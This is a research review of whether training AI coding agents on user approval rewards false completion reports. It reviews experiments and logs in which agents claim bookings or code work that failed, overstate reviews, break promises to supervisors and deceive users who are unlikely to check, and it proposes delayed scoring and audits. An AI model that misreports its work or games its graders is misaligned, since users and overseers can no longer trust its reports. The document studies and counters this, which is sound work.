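When the company records the signal may matter most, because the timing can change the result even if the agent, task and user stay the same. Suppose a user has a 10% chance each day of hitting one of the broken endpoints. The detection probability is close to zero within the first hour, 10% after a day, 52% after a week and 77% after two weeks. With *r* = *c* = 1, the expected score of a false report falls below that of a candid one on the seventh day if the candid report scores 0, and on the fourteenth if it scores −0.5. *RLHS* (2025) makes the related point that people are less uncertain, and harder to influence, when they judge outcomes they have already experienced.

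Waiting doesn't help if the user asks for the repair in a new session that the company never links to the original report. That report then keeps its full reward, and the repair may earn the agent a second one.

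## Experiments that train models on user approval

The inequality predicts when a false report earns more than a candid one, but not whether training would ever produce the false report. Training can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the model's attempts, and a model that already avoids lying might never make a false report. Researchers have tested this by training models on approval, or on a stand-in for it, in settings where the researchers know the truth.

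### A booking assistant whose tool always fails

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained assistants on ratings from simulated users. In one of their four settings, a user asks the assistant to book a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket. The assistant calls a booking tool, which returns an error, such as a failed database connection. The user can't see the call and knows only what the assistant tells them.

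The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and another copy of the same model played the user. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The assistant held conversations about many different bookings.
2. The simulated user rated the assistant's messages from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down.
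4. They trained the assistant on these with KTO, the method that the Qwen Team later adapted, and began again with the updated model.

The simulated user tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant almost always behaved acceptably before training, but within a few rounds it was misbehaving, and further training made the behaviour more extreme. It told some users that the booking had succeeded. With others, it questioned whether they should book at all, or acted as if it had never tried to book, for instance by asking for more details.

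In this setting, the chance of detection was close to zero and an honest report scored badly, so a false report was bound to earn a higher reward. The experiment also showed that random variation in a safety-trained model's answers was enough for training to discover false reporting. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more likely to misbehave after the same training.

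Like the booking assistant, a coding agent works out of the user's sight and then describes the result, but the experiment differs from a coding product in several ways. The booking tool never worked, so the assistant did not have to learn when to lie, and always announcing success would have worked just as well. The error message also included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error, so an honest assistant had little to offer. A coding agent that has migrated eight of ten endpoints has useful work to show and can propose a fix for the rest. The conversations also lasted only two turns, so misled users never discovered that they had no ticket.

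Williams and colleagues accept that a tool that always fails is unrealistic. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. Real people may also be more forgiving of an honest error message than a small language model playing a customer would be.

Evaluators still test agents for false claims of success. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) counts an agent's report of an order it never placed as a false claim, and scores trust separately from task completion.

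### A few easily influenced users

Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when most users give sound feedback. They used a different setting, in which simulated users discussed problems such as gambling or drinking with the assistant. Gullible users rewarded the assistant for encouraging the harmful habit, while the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the assistant learned to encourage those users' habits and give everyone else good advice.

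The assistant recognised the gullible users from a short profile that described their character. In a variation where half the users were gullible, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the assistant learned to identify gullible users by that. In another, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the assistant had to work out the difference during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

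These results concern harmful advice rather than reports on finished work. In the booking setting, no user could see the error, so there was no majority of careful users for comparison. But users of coding agents differ in how much they check, and an agent can detect whether a user runs tests or asks for evidence. It might learn to overstate its success only to users who never check. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a test with typical users could easily miss it.

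### Remedies that fell short

The researchers tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. In the setting about personal problems, this did little even when the safe examples made up 75% of the data. The examples did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked. Without the safe examples, training on user approval often left the scores unchanged.

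The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini filter out conversations it considered harmful before the assistant trained on them. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned instead to talk users out of booking, with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Such a filter removes only what the judge recognises as harmful. In a coding product, a filter that caught every false claim that "all ten endpoints work" might still let through reports in which the assistant avoids the subject and suggests starting on the next feature.

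The assistant's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When the researchers asked the model trained on personal problems to reason before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Developers can use simulated users without letting them decide the reward. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes training an agent in conversation with simulated users, but the agent earns a reward of 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with an automatic check of the result. As with Cursor's test-based rewards, an agent that fails a task then earns the same reward whether its report is honest or false.

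### Approval before and after the outcome

The experiments in *RLHS* varied when the user gave approval. A chatbot advised a customer who was choosing between three products. The chatbot could see a table of the products' prices and eight features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, and the researchers trained the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons.

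They scored the true benefit separately. A purchase that lacked the feature the customer needed scored −1, and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable option scored 1.

When customers rated the conversation straight away, their ratings rose throughout training while the true benefit fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though neither did. Other customers gave their ratings only after a simulation showed them whether the purchase met their needs. A chatbot trained on those ratings truthfully said that none of the products had 8K resolution, and ratings and true benefit rose together. The researchers saw the same contrast in restaurant recommendations and course advice.

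This supports the prediction that early feedback favours false claims and later feedback penalises them. But the customers who waited saw a simulated outcome for every purchase, whereas the user of a coding agent may not run into a broken endpoint for months.

### Programs that convinced human evaluators

The experiments with simulated users do not show whether real people would be as easy to mislead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with programming problems and questions about long passages. For the programming task, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to solve problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. They counted a program as correct only if it passed every test.

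The researchers did not have enough human judgements of programs to train on, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore gave the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgements, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators. They trained the model on this reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

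Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements. The table includes the two versions of the question-answering task, which used different reward models and a three-minute limit.

| Measure | Programming | Questions, reward model trained for the task | Questions, general reward model |
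|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 14.3 points | 6.0 points | 9.4 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 31.3% to 45.7% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Wrong answers judged correct | 29.6% to 47.9% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. On programming, the evaluators' error rate after the model was trained was close to the 50% they would have had by guessing, and nine of the ten made more errors than before. They spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier.

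The trained model's faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first one. In one case, only the trained model's program passed the evaluators' tests, even though it passed just 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original model's program passed 58.3%. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on testing.

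When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actual correctness instead, it answered correctly more often and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the weak reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The programming task resembles a coding product in that people judge code with a few quick checks, but the model wrote no completion report. The code itself and the evaluators' own tests misled them. A false impression of success can therefore arise without any false statement, but the experiment provides little evidence about how an agent would word its report.

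### What a later check changed

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who had co-written the paper with Williams, examined the code behind these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), they report serious faults in the question-answering task. The software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all, so it could reward a persuasive argument without being able to check it.

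The critics reran the version with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer base model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they used the newer model but cut the passages again, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended heavily on details of the setup and is weak evidence about training in which the model has enough information to be right.

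The programming task had a milder form of the problem. The software cut off roughly a third of the prompts. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was harder to read. The critics did not rerun this task or repeat any of the human judgements. In the longer version of their post, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect on programming.

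The same post includes a reply from the original team, who argue that cutting long inputs is common outside the best-funded laboratories and that they withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check it.

The programming result is still the better evidence of the two. The length limit could account for some of the unreadable code, but it doesn't readily explain why incorrect programs became better at passing simple tests, which is what the training rewarded. The critics do not dispute that training on users' feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in production. The GPT-4o update, five months after the experiments by Williams and colleagues, involved the same kind of signal.

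### Models that respond to what they believe is rewarded

In all these experiments, training reinforced behaviour that had earned a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model also acts on its beliefs about what will score well. Such a model could mislead people in situations that never came up in training, if it believed that misleading them would score well.

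The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader, the automatic process that scores a model's work, as rewarding task completion by any means, and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty. The other copy's documents described the grader as rewarding honesty and the leadership as wanting task completion by any means.

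Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could keep the promise or break it to finish the task.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

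The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In one transcript, the late model reasoned that its grader usually checks whether the tests pass. It promised not to use the tool, used it anyway and did not tell the user. The late model broke this promise nearly as often before it read any of the documents, so the large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The pattern also appeared in a second task, where the model had to decide whether to falsify a regulatory report.

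Højmark and colleagues also used documents that described graders and users as preferring different coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks. As training progressed, the model increasingly followed the preference attributed to the grader. Its behaviour changed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership. The team examined several other explanations for these results, including that later versions of the model simply absorbed the documents better, and found none that accounted for them.

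The experiment suggests that the same model can be candid or deceptive depending on what it predicts will earn a reward. If that also holds for user approval, an agent might overclaim whenever it predicts that a user won't check, even on kinds of work it never did in training. The experiment does not show that product signals make agents dishonest, because automatic graders rather than users scored that training run, and OpenAI trains its released models further.

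Current agents overclaim in controlled tests. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough for each model to read in full. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, it claimed a complete review or did not disclose the omission. The researchers did not vary how the models had been trained, so they could not determine whether user approval, automatic graders or something else produced the overclaiming.

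### The experiment that nobody has published

The most direct test would be to give users of a coding agent identical code with either an honest report or one that overstates the agent's success, then compare acceptance and ratings. No one has published such an experiment on a real product. Several studies come close, but each lacks an essential part of this test.

Kaufman and colleagues varied the comments on fixed pieces of code, but their participants did not decide whether to accept an agent's work. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) tested whether information about a programmer affects experienced reviewers' judgements. Seniority affected them and the use of AI did not, but the study did not vary claims about whether the work was finished.

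*PersonaCUABench* (2026) has the most relevant outcome. It tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who rate the result out of 5. In one group of 205 failures, average satisfaction was higher, at 3.47, when the agent misreported what had happened, as the incentive argument predicts. However, the false reports were not assigned at random, so the agents that made them may also have got further with the task, and no real person gave a rating.

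Comparing real projects is harder still. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of which agent-written performance fixes developers merge, notes that each agent describes its changes in its own template, so a simple comparison of descriptions would partly reflect differences between agents. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared fixes from the same agent and from the same repository, but an agent may still write a more confident description when its fix is better.

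*ParanoiaEval* (2026), a study of unnecessary defensive work by agents, used a method that would partly suit an experiment on completion reports. Developers with at least five years' experience rated records of agents' work without knowing which model had produced them. They were told to base their judgement on the agent's actions and the resulting files. An experiment on completion reports would have to omit that instruction, because it discourages people from relying on the report.

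Such an experiment need not be large. If 90% of users accepted the code after an overclaiming report and 87% after a candid one, a company would need about 1,800 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company could also ask for ratings on the first day and again two weeks later to see whether users changed their minds after finding the faults.

The main obstacle is that the company would have to deceive its customers. It could instead compare a candid report with a vague but true one, which would show a smaller effect. Or it could pay developers to take part and tell them the truth afterwards, though they may check the code less carefully than customers who depend on it.

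## What records of real use show about false completion reports

Logs of real sessions can show how often agents claim to have done more than they did, how often users object, and what happens after they object. They cannot show how users would have treated the same code with a different report. The published rates range from under 2% to over 80%, largely because each study counts something different.

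### Unsupported claims in ordinary work reports

Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, the public collection of logged agent sessions, and took one work report from each session where they could, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool output that came before it, and another checked the judgements. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went further than the record supported. They did not count a claim as unfaithful just because a test was missing.

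Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports, or 37.24%, and three or more in 57 of them. At this sample size, chance alone could shift the rate by about 4.5 points either way. They do not present the rate as an estimate for all of SWE-chat. Each session supplied one report regardless of its length, and some claims could not be settled from the record, so the true share could be higher.

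To see what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make, the researchers analysed a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Overstated success accounted for 69.3%. In the rest, agents misreported counts or check results, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave technical explanations they had not established. Because the set contains only claims that users challenged, it probably over-represents errors that are easy to notice.

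Some agents did real work but overstated what they had finished. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's request depended on. Another changed a form, ran a successful build and said all changes were in place, although other controls on the same page still had the old text boxes. In cases like these, passing tests would suggest success, and so would the code staying in the project.

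### What a count of complaints leaves out

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of the sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat, and the rest were chat histories that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory. A language model searched each session for breakdowns revealed by the developer's corrections or objections, and a further pass discarded those that the conversation did not support. Two annotators checked 200 of the 16,118 remaining breakdowns and judged 93% genuine.

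Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of episodes, or about 3,600. Only breaking an explicit instruction and misreading the developer's intent were more common. Typically, an agent claimed that a feature worked or a deployment had succeeded, and the developer replied that this was untrue.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints, and an episode enters the data only if the developer complains. If an agent falsely reports that all ten endpoints work and the developer asks for rate limiting next, the data will not include that false report. Suppose agents make 100 false reports and developers object to 30 of them. If the agents then learn to write more convincing reports and developers object to only 15, the number of recorded episodes halves even though agents still make 100 false reports. Tang and colleagues say that their study excludes breakdowns the developer never mentions.

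Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of episodes, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so the rising share does not necessarily mean that complaints about false reports became more frequent. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 5 per 100 messages while the share involving false reports rose from 20% to 25%, complaints about false reports would drop from 2 to 1.25 per 100 messages. The share was also higher in command-line tools (26.66%) than in code editors (20.36%), and the command-line sessions were concentrated later in the period, so the change in tools may explain part of the rise. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share still rose in each, but neither rise was statistically significant.

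Together, the two studies allow a rough guess at how often users object to false reports. Yang and colleagues began their search for challenged claims with 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' annotations. If these all came from the 5,785 SWE-chat sessions, users challenged about one false report for every five sessions. If sessions also average four work reports, and 37% of those include an unfaithful claim, there are about 1.5 such reports per session, and users would have challenged about one in seven of them.

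This guess depends on an invented number of reports per session, and the two studies define a false report differently. Many unfaithful claims are also too minor to be worth a reply, and some users fix a fault without mentioning it. Still, one in seven is far below one half, which is the break-even rate if a candid report scores zero and the penalty for a caught false report equals the reward for an unnoticed one.

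### Why the rates differ

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research lab Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, which seems to contradict Yang and colleagues. A language model judged the sessions for overselling, which means leading a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supported.

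Most of the gap comes from the definition of "severe". The rate for all overselling in the same sessions was 34.7%. To count as severe, a claim had to be flagrant, such as an invented test result, or have serious consequences, such as untested code going live. A second model generated arguments against each severe verdict, and uncertain cases counted as not severe.

Two of Transluce's examples show which cases it considers severe. In one, a faulty tool returned 16 blank answers to questions meant for the user. The agent made up an answer to each, recorded them as the user's decisions and committed the file. Transluce judged this severe. In the other, an agent listed a new navigation link under "Verified working" although it could not see the page. Transluce counted this as overselling but not as severe, because the user could check it by glancing at the sidebar.

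The 34.7% and the 37.24% aren't directly comparable, because Transluce judged whole sessions and Yang and colleagues judged single reports. If a session had four reports and each had an independent 37% chance of containing an unfaithful claim, 84% of sessions would contain at least one. False reports probably cluster in certain sessions, which would lower that figure. Even so, Yang and colleagues' standard seems broader. It includes miscounted files and mistaken technical explanations, whereas Transluce counted a claim only if it would mislead a reasonable user and an accurate statement would have been easy to make.

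| Source | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Sampled reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37.2% |
| Transluce | SWE-chat sessions with any overselling | 34.7% |
| Transluce | SWE-chat sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes of user pushback that involve inaccurate self-reporting | 22.6% |

The rate of overselling also varies by setting. In 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff, it was 5.7%, and only 0.1% of sessions had a severe case. Transluce does not establish why the rate differs, but its staff may have used different models, set different tasks or given clearer instructions.

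The SWE-chat figures also come from models that companies have since replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 78% of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce judged for overselling, and newer models may behave better. In OpenAI's simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its Codex agent, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though those flags cover more than false reports.

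### Reviews with known defects

Anyone judging a real session has to infer from the transcript what was true. Smyth and colleagues avoided this in OverclaimBench, their file-review test, by planting defects in the files and automatically checking which files each agent opened. Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

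The check was lenient, because reading a single distinctive line counted as opening the file. The table shows how each kind of report related to the defects the agents found.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and disclosed it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
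| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at a rate of 58.2%, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. A user who believed the claim would have had no reason to look for the missed defects.

The candid reviews missed the most defects. A user who rated reviews by the number of problems they found would therefore tend to rate the candid ones lowest, even without disliking candour. Training on those ratings could discourage admissions of incomplete work, because in this test the admissions tended to come with weaker reviews.

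When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to subagents, more runs covered every file. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, misleading reports became more common for the Claude models and did not become significantly less common for the GPT models.

These rates do not describe everyday use, since they come from five demanding scenarios that Smyth and colleagues built partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Similar cases do occur in practice. Nolan (2026) relays one from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*. A user gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix, and it reported that all 80 were done, but the user found that it had opened only 11.

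Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' final messages with the state of the database in simulated customer-service tasks. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also act on the system, and so could see whether a fix had worked.

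This pattern would fit with agents making fewer false claims to people who can check. A simpler possibility is that the customer's checking removed the false claims without making the agent more candid. Advani classified only the agent's last message, and a telecom customer who saw that a fix had failed could object before the agent wrote it. Advani does not treat the result as proof of cause, because there was only one set of tasks of this kind.

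### After the user objects

In the challenged cases that Yang and colleagues traced, the median number of further user turns was three, and a few long cases raised the average to 4.3. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages, compared with 17.90% in other sessions.

The first objection explains only part of the difference. After the researchers removed those messages, 30.71% of the rest still expressed dissatisfaction. A company that scores replies would therefore record several negative signals for many of these false reports.

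The comparison does not isolate the effect of the false report, because these users usually had faulty software too, which annoys people even when the agent admits the fault. To measure that effect, a company would have to compare these sessions with others in which the agent left the same fault but admitted it. The researchers did not match their comparison messages this way. They also selected cases in which the agent eventually admitted that its report was false, and they may have missed users who gave up, since a session may leave no log if the user discards the work.

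Agents seldom correct themselves before the user objects. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.33% of their episodes of all kinds. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. This understates self-correction, since every episode had to involve some pushback, but it suggests that users mostly have to expose false reports themselves.

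### Pull requests with inaccurate descriptions

Some agents deliver their work as a pull request. Its description serves as a completion report, and the reviewer's decision to accept or reject the change is public. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents and flagged 406 (1.7%) because their descriptions matched the code poorly. Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others. The flagged requests that were accepted took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others.

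This is weaker evidence than it first appears that reviewers punish inaccurate reports, because GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 flagged requests and reviewers accepted almost none of those.

| Agent | Flagged requests | Accepted when flagged | Accepted when not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
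| Devin | 11 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 | 50.0% | 69.3% |

With Copilot's requests excluded, reviewers accepted about 62% of flagged requests and 83% of the others, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to about 20. For Cursor, Devin and Claude Code, either the differences are too small or there are too few flagged requests to rule out chance.

Some flagged requests may have contained nothing worth merging. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a request is not empty and to look out for placeholder text, such as an agent's announcement that it is starting work. A reviewer who closes an empty request may be doing so because it contains no code, rather than because its description is wrong. Mismatches were still linked to lower acceptance after the researchers adjusted for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent, but a statistical model cannot adjust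 for everything that makes code bad.

The researchers used an imprecise formula to flag mismatches among the 23,247 requests, instead of reading every one. The formula compares the description's length with the amount of code changed, the kinds of file the description mentions with those the agent edited, and its wording with the type of task. On 600 requests that people had labelled, 74% of those the formula flagged were true mismatches, and it found only 55% of the true mismatches. Not all mismatches were overclaims. Of 432 that the researchers classified by hand, 45.4% described changes the agent had not made, but 22.0% left out significant changes that it had made.

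*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) also links how agents describe their pull requests to how reviewers respond. Clearer structure was associated with a better reception, though reviewers still merged some poorly structured requests, and code quality remained central. As in the work by Gong and colleagues, simpler or better changes may be easier to describe well.

The evidence therefore shows only that reviewers probably penalise mismatches they can see. Mismatches are unusually easy to see in a pull request, because the description and the code appear side by side. A user who only reads a message saying that all ten endpoints work has less to compare it with.

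### Greenblatt's explanation

Product signals are only one possible explanation for how often false completion reports occur. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives another in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). He argues that current models engage in "apparent-success-seeking", or trying to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of doing well. He thinks the main cause is poor grading of training tasks whose results are hard to check.

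Greenblatt worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on large and difficult jobs. In one, he asked an agent to convert a Python project to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something to finish. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it answered that it had not.

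If an agent can give the right answer as soon as somebody asks, ignorance does not explain why its report left that answer out. Greenblatt suggests that, in training, a grader that could not verify the whole task gave higher scores to attempts that skipped the risky parts without saying so. This is his best guess from experience, and he notes that his unusual workload makes such behaviour more common and more visible.

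Other work shows that automatic graders do have this weakness. Advani gave five language models the records of customer-service tasks and asked whether the agent had succeeded. When one false success and one true success were picked at random, the best judge in any set-up rated the false one as more doubtful only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident wording in the agent's messages raised the judges' completion scores whether or not the task was done, so training an agent on such scores would reward confident wording.

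Smyth and colleagues cite a case from production in which OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. This training may not have carried over from impossible tasks to long but feasible ones, or weak grading may not have been the only cause.

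Greenblatt does not blame these problems on training on users' reactions. He expects companies to train more on real usage in future, partly to fix them, but warns that this might instead teach models to care about whether anyone ever notices their shortcuts.

### What the rival explanations predict

| Explanation | Where false reports should be most common |
|---|---|
| Weak graders in training | On work the graders could not check, even if a user would spot the fault at once |
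| Product signals | On faults that users seldom notice, even if an automatic check could find them |
| Poor generalisation | On long or tedious jobs, if finishing was always easy in training |
| Pressure to save time or computing | Near limits on length, context or cost |
| Honest mistakes | Wherever results are easy to misread, with success understated about as often as overstated |

Smyth and colleagues offer the third explanation, which doesn't require any grader to have made a mistake. If a model could easily finish every training task, then "do the work" and "say the work is done" would always have earned the same reward. A model that had learned only to claim completion would look fine until it was given a job that was tedious to finish.

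Companies and researchers offer some support for the idea that pressure to save computing leads agents to stop early. Users complained in April 2026 that Claude Code had become lazy, and Nolan reports that Anthropic attributed this to several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. Nolan also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who says that companies train models to solve problems without too much computing, which can conflict with users' instructions. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of context. Such pressure explains why an agent stops early, but not why it reports the task as finished instead of saying that it stopped.

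Honest mistakes must account for some false reports. In the pull requests, agents failed to mention some changes they had made, and claimed others they had not made. But the false claims were about twice as common as the omissions, and mistakes alone don't explain that imbalance.

*Why do models task game* tests whether an agent's false claims are just a fixed habit. In one experiment, the model DeepSeek v4 Pro had to speed up a web dashboard without changing how it looked, and mark the work as ready only if it had done both. The instructions revealed that the automatic check for both requirements was off. In a few runs, the model marked unsuccessful work as ready after reasoning that nothing would catch it. Across the experiments, such behaviour varied with the model's beliefs about oversight, the grader's abilities and credit for partial success.

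*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* proposes a similar mechanism, in which a model guesses that its grader will check only superficially, sets itself an easy test and stops as soon as it passes. Both accounts suggest that agents respond to how closely they expect their work to be checked. Neither shows where agents learned this, since weak graders and inattentive users would lead to the same behaviour.

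### Why the records do not settle the cause

The main difficulty is that work that is hard for a grader to check is usually hard for a user to check too. Both can miss a subtle fault in a large migration, so a high rate of false reports on such jobs fits either explanation. Advani also found that agents that failed at easier tasks were more likely to claim success than those that failed at harder ones, which weak grading of difficult work does not obviously explain. One possible reason is that an agent that fails at an easy task is less likely to have met an error that revealed the failure.

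Researchers can also learn little from the logs about how companies trained the models. Claude models wrote 94.9% of the annotated responses in Tang and colleagues' SWE-chat data, and Anthropic has not disclosed whether it uses any product signal as a reward. Cursor is known to train Composer on users' reactions, and the SpecStory exports include thousands of Cursor sessions. But those exports do not record which model was running, and Cursor offers models from several companies, so nobody can use the exports to compare Composer with models trained in other ways.

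Two findings show that this kind of behaviour can arise without rewards based on users' reactions. Højmark and colleagues studied a version of o3 whose rewards all came from automatic graders, and it still became more willing to break a promise in order to finish a task. Each of the 12 models on OverclaimBench, which came from seven developers, gave misleading reports in more than half of its incomplete reviews, which suggests a cause common across the industry. Product signals could still make the problem worse or better, because companies can add them to training that already produces it.

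A company could separate the causes by looking at work that users and graders check differently. Users easily notice a misplaced button, but most test suites miss it. A claim to have run the tests is easy to check against the agent's log, but a user who never opens the log has to trust the claim. If training on users' reactions encourages overclaiming, false claims about running tests should become more common after that training, while false claims about buttons should not. If graders that see only test results are the cause, false claims about buttons should already be common before that training begins. Cursor saves a new version of Composer every few hours and could run this comparison on versions it already has, but it has not published one.

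## Ways to make product signals favour accurate reports

A company can change what its signals reward without first settling why agents make false reports. Suppose an accepted report of success scores 1 and a caught false report scores −1. A candid partial report scores −0.5, because users often reply by complaining about the missing work. If users catch 40% of false reports, a false report scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so training favours it over the candid one. By the earlier inequality, detection would have to exceed 75% for the candid report to score higher.

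### Waiting before scoring

Scoring later can raise detection because the score then includes reverts, bug reports and repairs. If users who miss the fault at first have a 10% chance of running into it each day, as in the earlier example, detection passes 75% on the ninth day.

To use these later events, the company has to link each commit or complaint to the session that produced the code. It also has to read the original report, because a repair to the two broken endpoints a week later looks the same in the project's history whether or not the agent disclosed the fault. If every later repair counted as a failure, an agent would lose reward for a fault it had admitted, so the penalty should apply only to faults that the report denied or left out.

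The experiments in *RLHS* support waiting for outcomes before rewarding the model, but they used simulated shoppers, and nobody has published a comparable test on a coding agent. The main drawback of waiting is stale data, which Jackson and colleagues limit by updating Cursor's model every few hours. A company could avoid most of this problem by training on quick reactions and using the delayed outcomes to choose which versions to ship. If versions with good early scores later needed more repairs that their reports hadn't disclosed, the company would need to change the quick reward.

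Waiting does little about faults in code that nobody runs, or about a false claim to have run the tests.

### Auditing a sample of reports

An audit compares a report with the agent's record of actions, so it can catch false claims that users miss. Suppose the company audits 10% of reports at random, without error. The audits catch a tenth of the 60% of false reports that users miss, raising the detection rate from 40% to 46%. The average reward for a false report is then 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08, still far above −0.5. Audits alone would reverse the incentive only if the company checked more than 58% of reports.

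A tenth is enough if the company also changes the rewards. With a penalty of *c*, the false report earns 0.54 − 0.46*c*, which falls below the candid report's −0.5 once *c* exceeds about 2.26. The company could instead leave the penalty at 1 and raise the candid report's score above 0.08.

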